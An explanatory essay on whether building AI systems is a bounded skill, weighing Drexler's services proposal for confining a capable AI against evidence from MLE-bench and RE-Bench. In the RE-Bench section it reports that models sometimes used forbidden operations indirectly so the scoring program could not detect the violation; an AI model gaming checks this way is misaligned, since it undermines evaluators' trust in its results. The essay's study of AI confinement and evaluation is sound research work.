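# What machine learning engineering benchmarks reveal about the competences AI design requires

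## Is designing AI systems a bounded technical skill?

Machine learning (ML) engineering is the work of preparing data, then choosing, training, debugging and tuning a model so that it scores well on a stated metric. ML research also involves choosing questions, inventing methods and producing evidence that they work beyond one case. AI systems now do a good deal of both, and researchers measure how well they do it with benchmarks such as MLE-bench and RE-Bench.

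The results bear on an old proposal in AI safety, which is to have a very capable AI build specialised AI systems and do nothing else. People would get translators, drug-screening models and chip designers without putting a general-purpose AI to work in the world. Much of the proposal's appeal rests on a guess that building AI systems is a bounded technical skill, one that a system can fully master without broad knowledge of the world or general reasoning. If so, the builder could stay ignorant of politics, persuasion and most other things that would make it dangerous. But if the work draws on broad competence, meaning reasoning and knowledge that serve many unrelated kinds of task, a builder good enough to be useful will be good at many other things too.

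The idea has taken several forms. In a 2015 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed specialised problem-solvers of superhuman ability. Their makers would limit the information the systems start with, control how much they take in while learning, and reset them between tasks. More recently, *Bounded AI might be viable* has proposed systems that would be powerful enough to deliver the benefits of superintelligence but would have large effects only within a chosen domain.

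### How people build a model

Suppose a factory wants software that spots cracked welds in X-ray photographs. An engineer first gathers data, here thousands of photographs, each with an inspector's verdict. The engineer then picks an architecture, the mathematical form of the model, which for images is usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the network a batch of photographs, computes a loss (a measure of how far the network's guesses are from the inspector's verdicts), works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, makes the adjustments and repeats. The engineer then evaluates the network on photographs that weren't used in training, because a large enough network can memorise its training set. The first score is usually disappointing, so the engineer changes something and repeats the process.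 This loop takes up much of the working day.

Some of the choices concern only the training procedure, such as how much to adjust the model's weights at each step or when to stop. Others depend on facts about welds. If the training and evaluation sets contain different photographs of the same weld, the score will overstate how well the model performs on new welds. If a missed crack is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, plain accuracy is the wrong metric.

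An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps by running code and using tools. Its scaffold is the software around the model, which supplies the tools, a memory and a procedure for trying and revising solutions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many tasks in ML engineering benchmarks are verifiable, meaning that a program can score the result against a fixed metric. In an open-ended task, the solver must also decide what counts as success. The weld problem is verifiable once someone has supplied the photographs, the split and the metric, but before that it is much closer to open-ended.

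### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for treating AI development as bounded work. It proposes "comprehensive AI services" as a likelier and safer route to the capabilities that many writers on AI risk had expected from a single agent that rewrites itself until it outstrips humanity. In a summary with the same title, the safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defined a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time.

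1. AI development is a bundle of loosely coupled technical tasks. Drexler's examples include devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips, along with consulting users, prototyping and testing. None of them calls for universal competence.
2. Advances in AI let people automate human tasks piece by piece. Whatever people still do by hand in AI development is a human task, so the same advances will reach it.
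3. Optimising an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. The job is to produce a design on given machines in an acceptably short time, and it involves no open-ended activity in the world. The same goes for designing the systems that do the designing.
4. Better tools speed up the making of the next tools. Progress becomes recursive, although no system in the loop modifies itself.
5. A collection of services that can produce new services on demand can in the end cover any task. A general agent is something that such a collection could build. The collection does not need one as a part.

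The argument depends mostly on the claim that optimising for a bounded task is itself bounded. This seems right, but the claim concerns bounds on time, resources and effects, not knowledge. Drexler's favourite example is translation, which maps one text to another and is about as bounded as a task can be. Yet Drexler expected a translation system to improve with deep knowledge of psychology, philosophy, history, chemistry and engineering.

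Drexler's report also argues that strong optimisation strips out whatever a task does not use, which favours narrow systems. A race car cannot carry a load of passengers, and an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route. Together, the two points imply that a system optimised for building AI should keep whatever knowledge helps it build AI and lose the rest. How much knowledge that leaves is an empirical question, because Drexler's reasoning is compatible with a builder that knows almost nothing outside computing and with one that knows nearly everything.

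The report also concedes that people still defined the search space, meaning the range of designs a program may try, even though programs could by 2019 tune training settings and discover new network components. Drexler expected new search spaces and the construction of tasks to depend on human insight "for some time to come". For example, a program can test every network depth from ten layers to a hundred, but that search would not reveal that the real problem is how the factory took its photographs.

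Drexler didn't think the whole enterprise was narrow either. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, he wrote that "Automated service development is general intelligence" (Drexler, 2019). This generality belongs to the collection of services, and the question for confinement is whether any single service must also be general.

### The first replies

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that complex tasks divide so neatly into separate services. Ngo's example was writing the reply itself, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. Ngo had formed that impression from conversations and essays, kept revising it while writing, and filled it out from a wide range of background knowledge. It is hard to say which service would store such an impression, or how it would be passed to an essay-writing service. Ngo objected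 only to modules whose roles and connections people must specify or at least understand, because systems that learn their own internal divisions tend to perform better. Ngo also observed that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it will probably be more efficient to build them once, in one system.

The most serious objection to the confinement proposal is Ngo's point that combining bounded modules to perform well on new tasks looks difficult and "will require a broad understanding of the world". An AI that builds AI systems is in much the same position, since it has to work out which combination of parts would do an unfamiliar job. Even if each service were narrow, the component that assembles them would have broad competence. Drexler's partial answer is that a component with broad knowledge can still do a bounded job. This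 preserves the services model, but it doesn't support the hope that the builder could do without broad knowledge.

In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai made a related point about a service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be. Training data are scarce and the past is a poor guide, so a forecaster based on narrow AI could easily miss consequences that have no precedent. A general-purpose reasoner might cope, but anyone who had one could use it in place of many of the narrow services, so AI would already have stopped being a collection of separate services. Asked whether he had ideas for building the forecasting service, Shah replied "Not really", and defended the model as an extrapolation from how AI had progressed so far.

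Shah also objected that in deep learning for vision and language, single systems that learn the whole path from raw input to final output had come to beat pipelines structured by hand. He therefore expected services to arrive first and unified systems to overtake them at most tasks. In an email that Shah posted with permission, Drexler replied that the apparent efficiency of unified agents comes from an "illusion of simplicity". He argued that people put the mechanism in an opaque box and forget that something inside it must still do the work. Neither side had much evidence in 2019 about systems that could do AI development, because hardly any existed.

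### What foundation models changed

In the same discussion, the commenter jvmncs imagined a language-modelling service that text classifiers, a keyboard corrector and a translator would all use. Each would pass its errors back to improve the service's shared representation of language. Something close to this soon became the dominant approach in the field: the foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

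*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (Barnett, 2023) argues that the 2019 report missed this and so got the economics wrong. Barnett read the report as generally expecting developers to train a new model for every task. If each model costs $1 trillion, a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion. If developers instead spend $999 billion on general ability and $1 billion adapting it to each task, one task still costs $1 trillion, but a hundred cost only about $1.1 trillion. These figures are invented, but the comparison is similar whenever general training is expensive and adaptation is cheap. Barnett still expected some specialisation, because large general models cost more to run. A small model can probably handle translation, while a chief executive's job plausibly rewards as much generality as developers can supply.

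In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) accepted much of this. He admitted that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and granted that large language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut the argument that one general system must be more complex than a set of services. But he concluded that "generality facilitates specialization." A model that knows a great deal is easy to adapt to a narrow role. Commercial practice fits this view. Northeastern University's *Context Matters* (2026) describes domain-specific AI, for jobs such as coding invoices, as a foundation model adapted through prompts, fine-tuning and similar techniques.

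This is a problem for confinement. The cheapest way to build a specialist in AI design is to narrow the role of a model trained on nearly every subject, but that model already has the knowledge confinement would withhold. Developers could still limit what a model learns, as the 2015 proposal suggested, but they would lose the savings that make foundation models attractive. Barnett added that flaws in a base model may carry over into every specialist built from it.

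### Must the designer understand the domain?

Another argument for broad competence is that a good AI system reflects choices about its domain, so its designer must understand that domain. A designer that can build systems for any domain must therefore understand a great many domains.

Drexler's own report contains a version of the premise: "Developing a new AI service requires understanding its purpose". He says this understanding comes from human requests, inferred preferences and feedback from use. His list of tasks for automated developers begins with modelling human concerns and interpreting human requests, before any building or testing, and these tasks are far from being closed technical skills.

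Still, an engineer can understand what a system is for without knowing the whole domain. The engineer with the weld photographs needs to know that a missed crack is serious, but doesn't need to know metallurgy. The stronger claim, that design requires broad understanding, comes from Ngo and Dai. Ngo argues that combining modules for new tasks requires such understanding, and Dai argues that narrow systems miss some consequences. Both were writing about services in general, and neither tested the claim on ML engineering.

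There are two decent reasons to doubt that an AI builder needs to understand the domain. Other people can supply the understanding, as when an inspector labels the photographs, the client chooses the metric, and the builder never learns what a weld is for. Data can also substitute for understanding, as when engineers build translation systems for languages they do not speak. But neither reason covers cases where the data mislead, such as when photographs of the same weld appear in both the training and test sets. Somebody has to know enough about the domain to frame the problem and notice when a score is suspiciously high. Whether the AI builder must have this knowledge depends on how much of the framing comes with the task. When a benchmark supplies the data, the train-test split and the metric, part of the work that requires domain understanding is already done, and a high score is evidence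 about the ability to do the rest.

### Three hypotheses

The closed-skill hypothesis holds that ML engineering is like chess, a deep, difficult and self-contained skill in which practice at the skill itself is what counts. Some recent writing comes close to this view without fully adopting it. Tom Reed, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs become good at the things they get the chance to practise, rather than accumulating a single general ability. Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a year or two in which public models perform well below their potential on work unrelated to AI research, because the best developers concentrate on skills that speed up that research.

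The broad-competence hypothesis holds that ML engineering is one of many demanding jobs that general reasoning and knowledge make possible. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* comes close to this view. It argues that most of a researcher's tasks are not "reasoning tasks" and depend on acting independently, handling more than text and staying coherent over long stretches of work, so an AI that could do the whole job could do most other jobs too. This claim is about the whole job, so it could hold even if the engineering part were a bounded technical skill.

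That possibility leads to the technical-core hypothesis, which holds that a body of technical skill exists and a system can acquire it more or less separately, but that its value depends on research judgement. This judgement involves deciding what is worth trying, what a result shows, when to abandon an approach and when the work is done. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) described their field in roughly these terms. They thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than idea generation, and named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the obstacles.

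The hypotheses make different predictions about four kinds of evidence. One is transfer, which is improvement on tasks that differ from those a system was trained on.

| Evidence | Closed technical skill | Broad competence | Technical core with broader judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems | A system with little general knowledge matches the best general models, even in unfamiliar subject areas | Specialists trail general models, and those that do well began as general models | Specialists keep up when the metric is given and drop back when they must frame the problem |
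| Correlations between benchmarks | Scores follow the amount of ML practice and only loosely follow unrelated abilities | Scores rise closely with scores in unrelated fields | Engineering scores follow coding skill; research scores depend more on general measures |
| Transfer | ML training helps with new ML tasks and little else | Gains run both ways between ML work and other work | Gains spread among well-specified tasks and fade in open-ended ones |
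| Failures | Bugs, poor tuning, wasted computing time | Misread problems and lost threads, as in any long job | Sound code in the service of a bad experiment, or a conclusion that the results do not support |

Some of these cells will be hard to check. Developers tend to improve their models at many things at once, so scores on two skills can rise together even if the skills are unrelated. Deliberate training of the kind that Paleka describes would instead make ML scores diverge from the rest, even if the work does need broad competence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists metrics for broad AI capabilities and benchmarks specific to AI research as separate indicators to watch, which is prudent while nobody can assume that they move together.

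### What a solver uses and what a task requires

Chess is the standard example of why we shouldn't read too much into a machine's success at a task. Human players use memory, planning and some psychology, and people once expected that a machine would need similar breadth. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that programs mastered chess without "understanding". *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the wider observation that several "grand challenges" in AI were solved by systems far less general than people had thought necessary.

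When a general model does well at ML engineering, its success doesn't show which of its abilities the task required. It may have used its knowledge of biology to clean a set of medical images, or it may have applied a standard recipe that would have worked as well on photographs of furniture. To find out what the task requires, researchers have to test systems that lack this broad knowledge. One narrow system that matches the general models is enough to show that the task does not require breadth, but a narrow system's failure is much weaker evidence that it does, since the builders may have had too little data, money or skill. Small models trained specially for ML engineering therefore matter more to the argument than their place on a leaderboard suggests.

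What AI design requires also depends on the resources available. With unlimited trials, a blind search through computer programs would eventually win any fixed contest without understanding anything. The useful question is what the work requires when resources are realistic and the problems are new to the solver.

### Competence without goals

Broad competence is different from having goals of one's own, and the safety argument goes wrong if it conflates the two. Drexler held that even superhuman knowledge of the world "need not in itself lead to strategic behavior". A translation system, for example, might know a great deal of chemistry and use it only to translate the next sentence correctly. In the discussion under Shah's summary, John Maxwell called generality and goal-directedness "likely orthogonal". By 2023 Drexler thought language models had shown that intelligence can emerge without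 goals. Unfortunately, in his view, they had also shown that a prompt can be enough to make such a model play the role of an agent with goals.

Ngo was less comfortable with the same component, an overseer that allocates other services across large projects. It would probably have to carry out complex plans over very long periods, and it is not obvious that anyone can train such a system to care only about its current task. Running a research programme takes longer than the hours or days needed to build a weld detector, and it has no natural end.

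If ML engineering requires broad competence, an AI system that designs other AI systems cannot be built with only narrow knowledge. Limits on its tasks, running time, resources and access to the world could still hold, but they would restrict only what the system does. The people relying on them would have no assurance that it lacks the ability to do more.

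## What ML engineering benchmarks ask agents to do

ML engineering benchmarks differ in how much of each problem's framing they leave to the solver. MLE-bench, a collection of old data-science contests, supplies nearly all of the framing, while RE-Bench, a set of seven problems closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory, supplies most of it.

### From 5,673 contests to 75

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning contests. A sponsor supplies data, a description of the problem and a metric. Teams submit predictions for test cases whose answers they can't see, and Kaggle ranks the teams on a leaderboard. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt 75 of these contests as tasks that an agent can attempt offline.

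The group, most of them at OpenAI, started from a list of 5,673 completed contests. They excluded the "Community" contests, which Kaggle vets less carefully, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. At least two engineers from leading AI companies checked every contest in the final set. Each contest had to require ML engineering that people still practise, use a metric that a program could compute locally, and take entries as CSV files, which are plain tables of predictions. Chan and colleagues also avoided data widely used outside Kaggle, to guard against contamination, where a test's questions or solutions appear in a model's training data.

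Chan and colleagues also required complete descriptions, so they rejected contests with major ambiguities that a reader could clear up only in Kaggle's discussion forum. And the training and test cases had to come from the same distribution, meaning that one process produced both. Models often fail in practice because this condition doesn't hold, as when a weld detector trained on images from one factory's X-ray machine is used on images from another's. The rule was sensible, since Chan and colleagues needed to cut new test sets out of the training data. But it lets an agent do well on MLE-bench without checking whether its data resemble the cases its model would handle in use.

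MLE-bench estimates how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution to each of its 75 contests, excluding model training time. The estimate is under two hours for 22 contests, two to ten hours for 38 and more than ten for 15. The subjects include taxi fares, whale calls, volcanic eruptions and the ink on ancient scrolls, and the original prizes came to almost $2 million.

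Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret even after a contest closes. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and checked that a sample entry scored about the same on the old and new sets. For the taxi-fare contest, which has 55 million training rows and fewer than 10,000 test rows, they took only 9,914 rows, because a tenth would have been hundreds of times the size of the original test set.

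Other splits required some thought about the subject. For a contest on the progress of a lung disease, the benchmark's makers kept each patient's records together so that no patient appears in both the training and test sets. This is the same problem as several photographs of one weld, but here the makers solved it for the agent. For a contest on fashion purchases, they held back the last seven days of sales, because the task is to predict what customers will buy next. They didn't always succeed in separating the data, and in its public notes on the benchmark's code, OpenAI lists a speech-recognition task whose training and test sets share speakers.

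### Rules and medals

An agent gets the description, the data and 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. Human contestants often had weeks or months. The agent can use a local program to check that its file is in the right format, but the program returns no score. Kaggle contestants can often submit up to five times a day and see their results on a public leaderboard, so in this respect the agent's job is harder. It has to hold back part of the training data, test its models on that part and decide how far to trust the result.

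MLE-bench's rules forbid agents to fill in predictions from their own knowledge. A language model could judge for itself whether an online comment is an insult, but here it has to train a separate model to do it. Chan and colleagues included this rule to stop agents from reciting remembered answers. The rule also prevents agents from applying their broad knowledge directly, so what an agent knows about insults can help only through the design of the model. Agents may not look up other people's solutions either, and a plagiarism detector compares their code with the top 50 public notebooks for each contest.

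To grade an entry, a program places its score on the contest's final leaderboard, as if the agent had taken part at the time, and applies Kaggle's medal rules. These depend on the number of teams. With 1,000 teams or more, bronze goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 5%, and gold to the top ten plus one more place for every 500 teams. In a contest with 1,200 teams:

- Bronze extends to rank 120, since 0.10 × 1,200 = 120.
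- Silver extends to rank 60, since 0.05 × 1,200 = 60.
- Gold extends to about rank 12, since 10 + 0.002 × 1,200 = 12.4 and only whole places count.

Smaller contests award medals to a larger share of teams. In a contest with 300 teams, the top 100 (a third) win at least a bronze, while in one with 80 teams, the top 32 (40%) do. Chan and colleagues say this sliding scale keeps the achievement needed for a medal similar across contests, which is plausible if big contests draw many casual entrants.

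The main metric is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze. In the contest with 1,200 teams, rank 1 and rank 120 count the same. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests, so almost no individual could achieve a perfect medal rate. But agents have an advantage because they compete against people who entered years ago with the tools of the time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, which can be large, as one of the older contests shows.

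### A contest on birdsong, step by step

Entrants in a 2013 contest had to identify the bird species calling in short outdoor recordings. Only 322 recordings have known answers, and Chan and colleagues set aside a fifth of them as the new test set, which leaves the agent about 258. The metric is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random recording with a given species than to a random recording without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

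In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model of the same name for ML engineering and traced a run by the model on this contest. They gave it 12 hours instead of MLE-bench's usual 24, but a much more powerful processor.

MLExpert began by computing hand-designed audio features, which are numbers that summarise a sound, such as how much energy falls in each frequency band. It fed them to LightGBM, a library that fits a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Designing the features requires some knowledge of which properties of a sound help to tell bird calls apart, but this is standard audio engineering and takes little knowledge of birds. The coding is routine. The agent's first solution had an ROC-AUC of 0.58, little better than guessing.

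**Pretrained audio networks.** The agent then switched to representations from PANNs, a family of neural networks that other researchers had trained on a very large collection of everyday sounds. Each network turns a recording into a list of numbers that captures much of what distinguishes one sound from another. This step mainly requires knowledge of the ML literature. A large network trained from scratch would learn very little from 258 recordings. An engineer has to recognise this problem, know that the usual solution is a pretrained network, and know which ones exist for sound.

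**Fine-tuning.** After PANNs, the agent used AST, a network that reads a spectrogram, which is a picture of a sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. This time the agent continued training the network on the bird recordings, so that its parameters adjusted to them. It added a small output network and attention pooling, which lets a model learn which moments of a recording deserve the most weight. Much of this work is coding, and it is harder than before because a large pretrained network, new components and an audio pipeline all have to work together. A mistake in the input format can ruin the score without causing an error message. Attention pooling also suits the data, because a bird may call briefly and then fall silent, but we can't tell from the code whether the agent chose it for that reason or followed a common recipe.

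**Schedules and averaging.** Finally, the agent changed the training schedule, which sets how large each parameter adjustment is as training proceeds, and averaged snapshots of the model taken at different points. Averaging tends to cancel errors peculiar to one snapshot. Gains from refinements like these are often small, so choosing the better version depends heavily on validation. An agent that holds back a fifth of its recordings compares versions on about 50 clips, and a rare species may occur in one of them or none, so a version can easily score higher by luck. MLExpert's scaffold includes a command for striking out a version whose validation score the agent has come to distrust. The final ROC-AUC was 0.964.

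How an agent uses its time matters throughout. Du and colleagues ran the same contest with an earlier version of the model, taken before the last stage of training. It started slightly ahead of the later version, at 0.60, and finished at 0.88. Both versions began with poor solutions, so most of the difference must have come from what they did with the remaining hours. An agent has to decide repeatedly whether to keep refining an approach or switch to another. This takes research judgement on a small scale, even when the problem, data and metric are all fixed, as they were here. However, Du and colleagues picked the contest as an illustration, and the test set holds only about 64 recordings, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

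Nothing in their account of the run required knowing how to tell birds apart, because the labels and the pretrained networks substituted for that knowledge. Neither PANNs nor AST existed in 2013, so part of any advantage over the original entrants comes from knowing about later research.

The tasks in MLE-bench probably require less breadth of knowledge than their range of subjects suggests. Engineers choose their methods largely by the type of data and prediction, such as classifying images or forecasting from a table, and Chan and colleagues sort the 75 contests into 15 such categories. An agent that knew the usual methods for each category could make a lot of progress without learning much about lungs or volcanoes. This gives some support to the closed-skill hypothesis, but the methods come from a large literature that changes every year, and the agent still has to work out which ones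 apply from a description of an unfamiliar subject.

### Seven research-engineering problems

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues introduced in 2024, has seven tasks, fewer than MLE-bench, and they are less standard. Each task is an environment consisting of a machine with instructions, some starting material and a scoring program. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) included all seven in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a wider study of the length of tasks that agents can complete.

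| Environment | What the solver must do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a graphics-processor program that computes running totals of a function | Logarithm of the running time on 100 billion inputs |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is out of order | Loss on web text |
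| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best balance between model size and training length, using only runs with less than a fiftieth of the final model's computing budget | Loss with the chosen settings, plus the error in predicting that loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model from a short list of operations that excludes division and exponentiation | Loss on web text |
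| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a useful chatbot | Share of comparisons won against two other versions of GPT-2, with another language model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and software that help GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 held-out problems solved |

The logarithms give equal credit for equal proportional gains. Cutting a run from ten minutes to five improves the score as much as cutting it from five to two and a half. Fix Embedding and Restricted Architecture MLM use log(loss − 1.5), so lowering the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 improves the score as much as lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0, because each step halves the excess over 1.5. The scores therefore still reward progress when improvements become harder to find.

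The seven tasks have little to do with subjects outside computing. Standard methods help less with them than with most of the Kaggle contests. In the task that rules out division and exponentiation, which modern language models normally use, the solver has to work out what these operations contribute and find a substitute. Fix Embedding tests diagnosis. The scaling-law task is the closest to research, because the solver designs small experiments, fits a trend to the results and makes a forecast about a model that takes much more compute to train. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) points out that the agent can't see its score on that task, so it can't simply try many answers and keep the best.

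Automatic scoring can miss rule violations. In the restricted-architecture task, Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the scoring program could not detect. They judged that this did not meaningfully affect their results.

### Agents and experts on RE-Bench

The human scores come from professionals with relevant experience, whom the researchers told to score as high as they could within eight hours. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark for agents at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The professionals could use AI tools, so this mark may be somewhat higher than it would have been without them.

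Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) compares the AI systems of 2024 with human experts. The best systems scored four times as high as the experts with a budget of two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the systems with 32 hours. On a few tasks, such as writing programs for graphics processors, agents already matched the experts and worked faster.

A 32-hour budget can be split into shorter attempts. Google used 16 attempts of two hours each and counted only the best attempt on every task except the scaling-law task. The experts' 32-hour figure must also combine several attempts, since they had a limit of eight hours.

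Easy recall of routine details explains at least part of the agents' early lead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts at tasks from their wider study and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. A language model can usually recall such details without looking them up. The ratio may also overstate the agents' advantage, because many people may have barely improved on the starting material after two hours, and four times a very small score is still small.

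The later reversal occurred because extra hours helped the experts more than the agents, presumably because a person builds on earlier failures, while an agent that starts afresh every two hours loses what it learned. Quick recall of technical detail would belong to a closed technical skill, but the ability to build on earlier work over a long day is harder to classify, since it would be as useful to a lawyer or a historian.

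In November 2025, Google reported results for a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. It left out the chatbot and Rust tasks because they need internet access. The new model scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the scaling-law task and on speeding up the fine-tuning script, and about the same on the other three. These uneven gains don't look like growth in one underlying skill, although with 24 runs per task some of the pattern could be chance.

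The overall score stayed well below the alert level that Google had set for automated AI research. Google takes some reassurance from this, reasoning that RE-Bench covers a narrow subset of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up the whole field by much. Because the benchmark is narrow, a high score would not show that a model could do the rest of a researcher's job.

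### What arrives ready-made

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes both MLE-bench and RE-Bench as verifiable tasks. Automatic scoring makes the tests objective, repeatable and cheap to run at scale. It also means that someone has already done a good deal of the work by defining the task and deciding how to measure success.

| Ready-made part | In MLE-bench | In RE-Bench | What the solver is spared |
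|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | A sponsor's description, after a check for ambiguity | Instructions for one engineering problem | Deciding what is worth working on |
| The metric | The sponsor's choice | Part of the scoring program | Deciding what would count as success |
| The data | Clean, labelled files with documentation | Usually included, often with a model or code to start from | Finding, cleaning and labelling data |
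| The final test | A hidden test set | A fixed test set or a timed run | Deciding what evidence would settle the matter |
| Proof that the task is feasible | A leaderboard of human entries | At least one person has completed each task | Recognising that a problem has no good solution |
| The stopping point | 24 hours | A fixed time budget | Deciding when the work is done |

The data row probably has at least one exception. Kwa and colleagues describe the chatbot task without mentioning any training examples, so the agent presumably has to find or write them. In MLE-bench, the agent also has to make its own validation split, as in the birdsong contest.

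A contest's sponsors can do much of the work in advance. In one of the chemistry contests, entrants predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. The sponsors, a group of British universities, explain why chemists want this number and why the exact calculation is too slow, at days or weeks per molecule. They supply the position of every atom and split the data so that no molecule appears in both the training and test sets. Their metric averages the error for each type of interaction, takes the logarithm of each average, and then averages these logarithms over all types. A 1% reduction in error therefore counts equally for every type, whatever the size of its typical errors. Someone who knew the field had to choose this way of combining errors, but an agent can optimise the metric without understanding the reasons for that choice.

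Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research may not even begin with a clear problem statement, and that working out the data and the metric is part of the problem. But the birdsong run supports their view that the contests test several core skills, including preparing large data sets, managing long training runs and debugging models that perform badly.

Kirgis and colleagues name three things an agent can't do by raising a fixed score: choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed and it is time to start again. The first two are almost entirely absent from both benchmarks, and the third appears in a weaker form. MLExpert did abandon its decision trees, but it could see from its own score how badly they were doing, while a researcher with a muddled question has no such score.

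Kwa and colleagues add some differences that are less specific to research. In all their tasks, which include RE-Bench, nobody competes or cooperates with the solver, the environment changes only if the solver changes it, and a single mistake is very rarely fatal. They rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors, and agents did worse on the messier ones, even after allowing for length. But performance was improving at a similar rate on cleaner and messier tasks, so messiness seems to have been a handicap rather than a fixed barrier.

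The tasks also require little context, the knowledge people gain by working in one place for a long time. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real problems from one of their own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Experts and agents attempting RE-Bench both lack context, as the contractors did, so comparing them doesn't show how an agent would fare against a researcher who has spent a year on the project.

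People could keep supplying these parts for a confined builder, but doing so takes skill. Kaggle had already vetted 586 contests to a higher standard than its Community contests, yet after screening them by hand, Chan and colleagues used only 82, including seven reserved for developing agents. Some of the others failed for reasons unrelated to clarity, such as a restrictive licence. Even experienced engineers sometimes get a split wrong, as the speech-recognition task shows.

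## What changes MLE-bench scores: models, scaffolds, compute and leaks

In MLE-bench, people supply the scaffold as well as the problem, the data and the metric, so a medal may partly reflect what the engineers who wrote it know about running experiments. Comparisons that change only the model, the scaffold or the compute give a rough idea of how much each contributes.

### The first results, from October 2024

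Chan and colleagues first ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. AIDE is built for Kaggle contests and keeps prompting the model for a better solution until it has produced 500 or time runs out. The other two scaffolds are general-purpose, and their runs often ended early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. Some of AIDE's advantage therefore came from running longer, which a simple loop can enforce.

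The group then kept AIDE and changed the model. The medal rate ranged from 3.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 16.9% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

| Model and scaffold | Attempts with a valid entry | Attempts with a medal | Medals per 100 valid entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20 |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% | 16 |
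| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 51.1% | 7.6% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% | 8 |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% | 2 |

The last column divides the medal rate by the share of valid entries. o1-preview won more than five times as many medals as Llama but less than twice as many per valid entry, so much of Llama's shortfall came from failing to produce valid entries. GPT-4o produced roughly the same number of valid entries in all three scaffolds, but those it produced with AIDE won medals at a much higher rate. These ratios are rough, because a weak model's valid entries may come mostly from easy contests.

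Allowing eight attempts per contest doubled o1-preview's score to 34.1%, and GPT-4o with six attempts (17.0%) matched o1-preview with one. These figures use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. If an agent has won c medals in n runs of a contest, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent with 2 medals in 16 runs has an estimated 12.5% chance of a medal with one attempt and about a 77% chance (1 − 3,003/12,870) with eight. But somebody with the test answers has to pick out the winning attempt, so pass@k overstates what the agent could achieve alone.

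More time and hardware helped less. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100. It was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences could easily be chance. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read, GPT-4o never tried to use the second GPU. Agents rarely considered how long their code would take, and some ended their own runs by overloading the machine. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) later built running time into the scaffold by giving slow versions of the code less credit, so its agent prefers one hour of training to four when the results are similar.

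### The leaderboard since 2024

The public MLE-bench leaderboard labels contests Low, Medium or High by how long an engineer would need. The 22 Low contests also form MLE-bench Lite, a test that takes fewer resources to run. As of February 2026, the agent in *MLEvolve* (2026) had the highest score not flagged for using leaked answers, at 61.3%.

| Date | Agent | Model | Low | Medium | High | All |
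|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.2% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | 57.9% | 40.0% | 59.6% |
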